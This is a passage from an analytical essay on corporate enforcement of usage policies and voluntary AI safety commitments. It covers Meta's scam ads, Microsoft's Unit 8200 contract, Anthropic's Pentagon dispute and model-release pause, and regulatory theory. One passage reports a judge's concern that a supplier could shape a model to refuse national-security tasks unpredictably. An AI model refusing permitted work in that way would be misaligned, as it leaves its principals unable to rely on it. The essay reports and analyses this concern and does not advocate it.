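AI companies do face cases where enforcement is expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that worsens AI's risks. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its recent revenue came from rule-breaking customers. But outsiders rarely learn what enforcement would cost in a particular case, or what managers said about the cost. Meta is an exception because many of its internal documents leaked.

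### Meta's scam advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, forbids advertisers to run scams. In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported that Meta's staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion. The staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, and Meta banned those it was at least 95% certain about. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, *S* the harm from leaving a scammer alone and *W* the harm from banning an honest business. Banning does less harm on average when:

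*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

At *p* = 0.95, the two sides are equal if *W* is 19 times *S*. So a 95% threshold makes sense for a company that considers a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. It's hard to believe the public would agree. But Meta loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, while victims bear most of the loss when it leaves a scammer alone.

Meta charged suspected scammers below the 95% threshold more to win ad auctions, which makes the threshold somewhat easier to defend. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The surcharge seems to have done some good, but it mainly drives out barely profitable scams, since those that take the most from their victims can best afford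 to pay it.

Meta was also more lenient with customers who spent more. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Part of the gap may come from ad volume. A business that runs a thousand times as many ads can collect more strikes even if a smaller share of them break the rules, so a fair comparison would use strikes per ad.

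That excuse doesn't apply to an exchange between Meta employees in May 2025. Staff had found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that ran $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through large agencies that Meta gave special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team checked that the sales side wouldn't object, then proposed instead to close accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

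In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team had used the whole allowance on those ads, it could have eliminated only about 4% of that revenue. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

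Meta could enforce its ad rules much better when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta told the team to pause after what was described in one document as a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg), and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

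Meta replied that the documents give a selective picture, and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Both points may be true, but Meta declined to give a corrected figure. It also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

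### Advertiser verification and the "not findable" ads

Meta could also have checked every advertiser's identity before running their ads. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that Meta estimated it would spend about $2 billion introducing the checks and lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue from advertisers it would have to block. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach $7.9 billion a year. Staff thought Meta could start in any country within six weeks. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and says it has now checked more than 90% of them, so a large advertising company can evidently afford to do it.

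Meta chose what its documents call a "reactive only" stance, under which it would accept universal verification only where the law required it. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, far less than Meta earned from the ads. Stone denies that Meta's policy is to act only when forced.

Meta feared that Japanese regulators would soon require verification, and it knew that they judged its performance by searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Soon they went four days without finding any. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, Japan did not require verification, and Meta added the method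 to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals were real, and each one may have saved somebody money, but they ruined the library as a test. If the regulators' keywords matched 5% of all scam ads, Meta could delete every match and leave the other 95% running.

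Taiwan made it more expensive for Meta not to act. It first required verification for financial advertisers, then extended the rule to all advertisers when Meta was slow to comply. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam ad would bring a $180,000 fine, and calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta rushed to comply before the deadlines. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%.

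Many of the blocked ads then ran somewhere else. Scammers usually target several countries at once, so when Meta stopped showing an ad in Taiwan, its system showed the ad more often in the others. A March 2025 document says that the revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. Meta therefore recovered much of the money it would have lost, and people in countries without such a law saw more scam ads. Taiwan's government credits its stricter rules with a 96% fall in investment scam ads. That is consistent with the 29% figure, because Taiwan also scans ads with its own software and runs a portal where citizens report them.

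Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified. A 29% reduction in fraud is incomplete but still large, and Meta decided against it in most of the world after calculating the cost.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a plausible excuse that Meta lacked, because it couldn't see much of what its customer, Israel's Ministry of Defence, was doing. The relevant part of the ministry was Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying agency.

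In early 2025 the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees protested. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally, hired an outside firm to help, and announced on 15 May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

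On 6 August the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry used.

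This was prompted enforcement. It came 50 days after the Guardian's report and more than four months after the first review found nothing. Even the first review followed press reports and protests.

Customer privacy explains some of the delay. Cloud providers promise not to read what their customers store, and few hospitals or banks would use one that did. Microsoft can see how much storage a customer buys, in which country, and which AI services it uses. But the bill for a huge archive in the Netherlands looks much the same whether it holds phone calls, drone footage or backups. Smith said that the reviewers never looked at the ministry's content, and he credited the Guardian with having sources who knew things Microsoft couldn't learn under its privacy commitments.

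But the second review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Microsoft already had most of those records in May. The reviewers did learn from the Guardian's report which unit and which country to look at, which makes a search much easier. The Guardian also reported that some executives suspected employees in Israel had not been fully open during the first review. Both would help explain why the first review missed the evidence, but neither involves customer privacy. Microsoft could also have asked the ministry in writing what it was storing, and made continued service depend on the answer.

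A company has much more to lose by cutting off part of an allied country's military than by banning a spammer, and few technology companies have done it. But Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, and doing nothing would also have hurt the company because the protests were continuing. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, so Microsoft's action probably did little to interrupt the surveillance.

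### The Department of War and Anthropic's two restrictions

Outsiders demanded stricter enforcement from Microsoft, but in 2026 the US Department of War (Department of Defense) pressed Anthropic to drop two of its restrictions.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Talks failed in February 2026, and the government named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department remove a supplier's products from its systems and stop contractors from using them in department work.

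The department's main argument was that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful military tools. It was also worried about control. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an appeals judge, Gregory Katsas, who found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". This fear has some basis, because the supplier of an AI model trains it to refuse some requests, and a buyer can't easily check which requests it will refuse in the middle of an operation.

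Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that existing law doesn't stop the government from using AI to build detailed profiles of Americans from data it can legally buy. Allowing "all lawful purposes" would therefore permit some of the uses the company most wanted to rule out. Its legal case is about the label the Pentagon gave it as punishment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the label gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department didn't provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

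If the department only disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have ended the contract and bought a different model. That would not have removed Claude from software that other contractors build for the military, so the control argument gives some reason for going further. But that argument would apply to any AI company that trains its models to refuse some requests, including all the large ones. The department used the label against the company that had publicly refused its demands, which makes retaliation a more likely explanation.

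The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one of the designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse predicted on 20 November that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

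Anthropic lost a major customer by keeping its two restrictions, which is good evidence that it means them. The refusal also brought some benefits, as the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days. But Anthropic was defending its right to have a rule, which is different from catching someone who breaks it. The company probably couldn't detect a violation on a classified military network, where it can see far less than on its own service.

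Outside pressure can therefore weaken a rule as well as strengthen its enforcement, especially when it comes from a government that is also a large customer. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within a day of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement contained similar limits, although it allowed all lawful uses. Other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. A company can avoid the same dispute by leaving such a restriction out of its next contract, and outsiders will probably never know that it considered including one.

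### Anthropic's pause on new models

Anthropic has also delayed product launches. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive published Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes new laws for AI companies and describes what Anthropic already does voluntarily. According to a passage from the essay quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

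If Anthropic released a more capable model without good classifiers, it would be selling a product whose usage policy it couldn't properly enforce. The pause is a decision about Anthropic's own conduct, but it is also a case where enforcing the usage policy requires holding back a launch.

Separately from the release pause, the essay announced that Anthropic was putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The estimate does not measure how much revenue the release pause costs.

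Amodei calls the delays "costly" but gives no figure. The release pause costs Anthropic the extra revenue the new models would have earned, plus the business of any customers who switch to a competitor while they wait. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models. Because the pause is on "general" release, it may also be able to sell the new ones to selected customers, which would lower the cost.

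Investors didn't seem alarmed by the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One price movement is weak evidence, particularly when the company had been public for less than a month and was rumoured that same weekend to have made a codebreaking breakthrough. If investors were right that the pause made Anthropic more valuable, it wasn't much of a sacrifice, though it could still show commitment if Anthropic's managers expected to lose money when they decided on it.

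They could also expect some gains. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies copy a practice once they hear they are losing candidates because of it. The essay also asks Congress for rules that would slow down Anthropic's competitors, and a company can argue for such rules more convincingly if it is already holding back its own models.

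It is also unclear how much outside pressure contributed. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that staff at both companies feared their executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned the training delay, so it had decided on the delay before the article came out. Amodei says that no safety incident triggered the delay. The essay describes the release pause only as recent, so the pause could have come before or after the protests. Anthropic says it found the weakness in its classifiers itself, which would make the pause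 unprompted unless someone outside had already complained about the classifiers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. The release pause looks more like the first of these, and it is much better evidence of commitment than 11.4 million bans. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published the standard for its classifiers before they failed to meet it. Without a published standard, the company can decide that the classifiers are good enough whenever waiting becomes too expensive. Anthropic's response to a competitor releasing a stronger model during the pause would be the most informative evidence. If Anthropic then launches within days without publishing new test results, it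 probably wasn't waiting for better classifiers.

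## Scoring whether companies keep voluntary safety commitments

Anthropic held back its new models in November 2026, nine months after it had removed a promise to do roughly that from its safety framework. Anyone scoring Anthropic only on whether it kept its current promises would not credit it for the pause or penalize it for removing the promise. A fair score has to cover what the company did, what it had promised at the time, and what it had promised earlier.

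### Turning a promise into yes-or-no questions

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments range from testing models for dangerous abilities to researching the risks AI poses to society. Many are too vague to score as written. For example, one includes "protecting children" without specifying from what or how.

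Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and wrote criteria for meeting each indicator. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the criteria. Leaks and news reports didn't count.

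One indicator comes from the commitment to secure model weights, which includes a "robust insider threat detection program", a way to catch employees who might steal them. The researchers looked for evidence that each company had such a programme for its flagship model. Adobe had published nothing relevant, so it scored zero. Amazon scored zero because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its flagship. Anthropic scored one because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. (That policy is a voluntary safety framework, separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements.)

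Anthropic therefore earned the point for a statement in a policy, and would have earned it even if the programme had never caught anyone. A stricter indicator could require that an outside security firm had tested the programme in the past year. Nearly every company would probably score zero, but a score of one would be much stronger evidence that a company was keeping its commitment.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple came last with four (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Securing model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero for weight security in the paper's text but full marks in the score tables, which would raise the average to 23%. Marking AI-made audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that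 made neither got the points automatically.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. About half of the scores were ones, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, and the actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

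### What a zero means

Another indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. Only Google and Inflection got this point. Anthropic scored zero on it, yet it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, so its staff evidently had some power to enforce its rules.

A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to show their work. If nobody gets a point by mistake, then:

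share of companies that score = share that keep the promise × share of those that publish proof

According to the paper's text, one company in 16 scored on insider threats. The other 15 may have had no insider-threat programme, or they may have had one and not disclosed it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. But each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

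A score of one can also overstate how well a company keeps a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did the opposite elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior, because the study has no record of what companies would have done without it. Every company earned points for reporting its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

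To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to score both the signers and similar companies that didn't sign, before and after the signing date. Suppose the signers' scores rose from 35% to 53% while the others' rose from 25% to 43%. Both groups gained 18 points, so signing would appear to have added nothing. Even this comparison could mislead, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning to improve may have been the most eager to do so.

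### Promises too vague to break

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is far more demanding than anything in the White House list, but each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise's value depends on what the company writes in its safety framework.

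In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores are low partly because the field is young, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

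These scores measure what companies promise, so a company that scores 34% could be keeping all of its promises or none. Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept vague commitments. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

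A company that promises to consider a pause keeps that promise even if an executive only thinks about it briefly. A count of broken promises therefore favours companies that promise nothing definite. Laws that let the state fine a company for violating its own framework, such as California's SB 53, could favour them too.

Some promises are much easier to check. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders can see whether each report appears on time. In February 2026 it also set a goal of finding ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording and deadline, and records that the company met it on 6 October. Outsiders can see that Anthropic didn't lower the target, but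 they have to rely on the company's word that it met the goal.

### Four companies that weakened promises to pause

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than its competitors'. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026),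 the findings suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic can't have started the trend, because OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Google and Meta may have followed Anthropic, since both published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, less than two months after its change, but either could have dropped its promise in an earlier version.

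The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are weaker evidence than its findings about particular promises. Anthropic got the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+, but each of the seven reviewers chose how to weight the 37 indicators, and the institute couldn't verify what companies reported. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. By contrast, anyone can check a claim about a promise to pause by reading the company's old and new frameworks.

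### Two revisions in Anthropic's documents

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said that if it couldn't show it had the required safeguards, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this on 24 February with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. If every company adopted these conditions, they could all keep racing without breaking their commitments.

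Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments have acted more slowly than it hoped, and that a single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards.

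The argument about careless rivals is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and that it put its current safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it became difficult. This is more honest than breaking it later, but nobody can now learn whether Anthropic would have kept it under those conditions.

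Outside opinion of the change was mixed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats it as a matter of trust and examines how far Anthropic broke its promises. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judges that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

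In April 2026 Anthropic restored a little of what it had removed by adding that it might consider pausing in other cases too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. It did pause in November, and Johnson reports that Amodei may extend the six-week delay if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January.

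The other revision, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the insider threats covered by Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people make biological weapons. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

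Anthropic says in its change log that the danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to cause this than theft. It also argues that few employees could steal a model. This is only partly convincing, because one employee who put the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic began applying the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It may have lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it, or it may have realized only during implementation that the standard required the wrong thing. Either way, Anthropic would keep its point on the White House indicator, since it still had controls against less capable insiders.

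### How to catch a rewritten promise

A company that expects to miss a commitment can rewrite it first and stay formally compliant. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an independent trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could publish a weaker rule and release a model under it on the same day without violating the policy.

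To catch this, an outsider can save every dated version and compare them subject by subject:

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between full assessments of a model's improvements | Three months (2023) | Six months (October 2024) | Weaker |
| Insiders outside the ASL-3 standard | Only highly sophisticated ones working for a state (March 2025) | All sophisticated or state-compromised ones (May 2025) | Weaker |
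| Safeguards that fall short | Restrict deployment and scaling (May 2025) | Delay only under two conditions about competitors (February 2026) | Weaker |
| Outside scrutiny | Ask experts for feedback (May 2025) | Public outside review of some risk reports (February 2026) | Stronger |

File-comparison software finds small edits easily but is little help with version 3.0, which is a complete rewrite. Anthropic's change log doesn't help much more. It has a full paragraph on the insider revision but only two sentences on the rewrite, one of which is a link to the announcement. Keeping a log is still useful. Stelling and colleagues warn that without logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

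A company can also weaken a promise without changing its wording, by redefining a term it depends on. Anthropic's delay commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. It argues that a steady trend may simply continue. That reasoning may be sound, but the change also removes one way the delay commitments could have taken effect.

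It also helps to compare the date of each change with the date the promise came due. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's reason for the change was that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. That may well be true, but the company dropped the commitment at about the time it would have applied.

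A company can sometimes improve a commitment by loosening it. Anthropic, for example, allowed more time between assessments because the three-month limit had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. A scorer can accept that reason and still record the change.

The simplest safeguard is to score a company against both its current promises and its original ones. Suppose a company makes ten promises, deletes three that it is about to miss, and keeps six of the remaining seven. It scores 86% against the current list and 60% against the original, and the difference of 26 percentage points comes entirely from the deletions.

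## Deciding how hard to press with responsive regulation

Companies can rewrite their promises, so someone outside has to decide how to respond when a company breaks or weakens its rules. The response could be an informal warning, a fine or removal from the market. The best-known theory of how to choose is responsive regulation, developed by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only when a firm fails to cooperate.

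### Firms with mixed motives

Scholars and regulators had long disagreed about whether firms obey the law out of fear or because somebody persuades them. Ayres and Braithwaite think both are true, often of the same manager. Some of their evidence comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing home inspectors in Australia and the United States. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, profit-making homes often agreed to expensive changes, which managers explained by saying that it was the law or that it was best for the residents. Other owners set a low minimum standard of care and maximised profit once they had met it. Even so, two of these homes, both depressing, took a substantial loss to look after residents who had run out of money.

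Persuasion alone will fail with firms that care only about money, but threatening every firm insults managers who meant to comply and pushes firms to hire lawyers and look for loopholes. Punishment is also expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to the 5% was credible. That was one official's impression, but it shows why punishing a few firms might lead many others to comply.

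AI and platform companies seem just as mixed. A team at Meta halved the share of the company's Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads, and managers disbanded the team. Outside pressure can work by strengthening the staff who already want to enforce the rules. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside to point out a danger that head office wouldn't pay to fix. One nursing home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor."

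### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid is a regulator's set of sanctions in order of severity. Ayres and Braithwaite's example starts with persuasion, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does. It is a pyramid because most cases should end at the base and very few at the top.

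The middle rungs give a regulator credible penalties for minor breaches. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a station off the air, the station won't believe a threat to do so over a minor breach. Middle rungs also discourage stalling, because the regulator can raise the penalty while a firm delays. Otherwise, a firm that expects to negotiate has a reason to wait, since delay postpones its costs and may win concessions.

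X's response to the Grok scandal fits this pattern. After a letter from Ofcom, X introduced only the limit to paying subscribers. The wider block came after Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Other pressure on X was also growing that week, so the block can't be credited to Ofcom alone.

Ayres and Braithwaite's most surprising claim is that a more severe top sanction leads to gentler regulation, because firms settle earlier when they have more to lose. They call a regulator with huge powers that it rarely uses a "benign big gun". A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster of these, including the central bank, which could take over other banks but relied on quiet persuasion. But the study acknowledges that its data couldn't show how effective the agencies were. An agency that never uses its powers may be getting full compliance, or it may be timid. McRae's study of Google's Play Store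 is better evidence for the claim, because violent threats fell without Google removing any apps.

A sanction held in reserve works only if firms believe the threat. British water pollution inspectors once relied on bluff because the courts imposed tiny fines. They talked up the humiliation of appearing in court and said little about the fines. A bluff like this can work for years with firms that dislike conflict, but it can fail the first time a determined firm goes to court.

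### Enforced self-regulation

A government can also escalate against a whole industry. It begins by letting firms regulate themselves. If they abuse this freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government punishes it for breaking them. The government can then write the rules itself and, as a last step, make punishment automatic.

Under enforced self-regulation, a regulator approves the firm's rules or sends them back if they are too weak. The firm sets up its own inspection group, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime.

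Ayres and Braithwaite favour this arrangement partly because insiders can find more. At one Australian drug factory, the parent company sent three inspectors for more than a week, twice a year and without warning. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A quality manager at another firm suspected laboratory workers of ignoring bad results, so he secretly tested them with samples of understrength medicine. Government inspectors had no legal power to do this. An AI company could test its reviewers the same way, by planting fake violations and counting how many they catch.

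But a company that is better able to police itself may not be more willing to, so the duty to report is important. That duty would have required Meta's head of compliance to tell a regulator when colleagues spared the company's Chinese ad agencies to protect revenue. If a regulator also had to approve the rules, a company couldn't publish a weaker rule and rely on it the same day. California's SB 53, which lets the state fine companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, is a partial version of this arrangement.

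### The enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, also recommends starting gently, even though he assumes that firms care only about costs and that conscience plays no part. He models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

In each round, the firm complies or evades, and the regulator is flexible or strict. A flexible regulator overlooks technical breaches if the firm achieves the rule's purpose. One California manufacturer switched to a thicker oil, which reduced its emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have and cost far less. In another district, a firm fought its regulator over a similar rule for years and ended up with an expensive scrubber that reduced emissions less.

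Scholz measures the firm's payoffs in millions of dollars. Simpler numbers show the same structure:

| Payoff | The firm | The regulator | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*, temptation | Evades | Is flexible | 5 |
| *R*, reward | Complies | Is flexible | 3 |
| *P*, punishment | Evades | Is strict | 1 |
| *S*, sucker's payoff | Complies | Is strict | 0 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by evading than by complying, whatever the regulator does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is flexible, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict. Repeated meetings change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, starting out flexible and then being strict if the firm evaded last round and flexible if it complied.

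The result depends on the discount factor, *w*, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth to the firm today. It combines the firm's impatience with the chance of a next round. If a firm values a dollar next year at 80 cents today and sees a 10% chance of never meeting the regulator again, *w* is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Against tit-for-tat, the firm's main options are worth:

- always complying: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)
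- always evading: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)
- evading every other round: 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + … = 5 ÷ (1 − *w*²)

Complying is at least as good as always evading when *w* is at least (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*) = 2/4 = 0.5. It is at least as good as evading every other round when *w* is at least (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*) = 2/3. Both conditions have to hold, so tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when:

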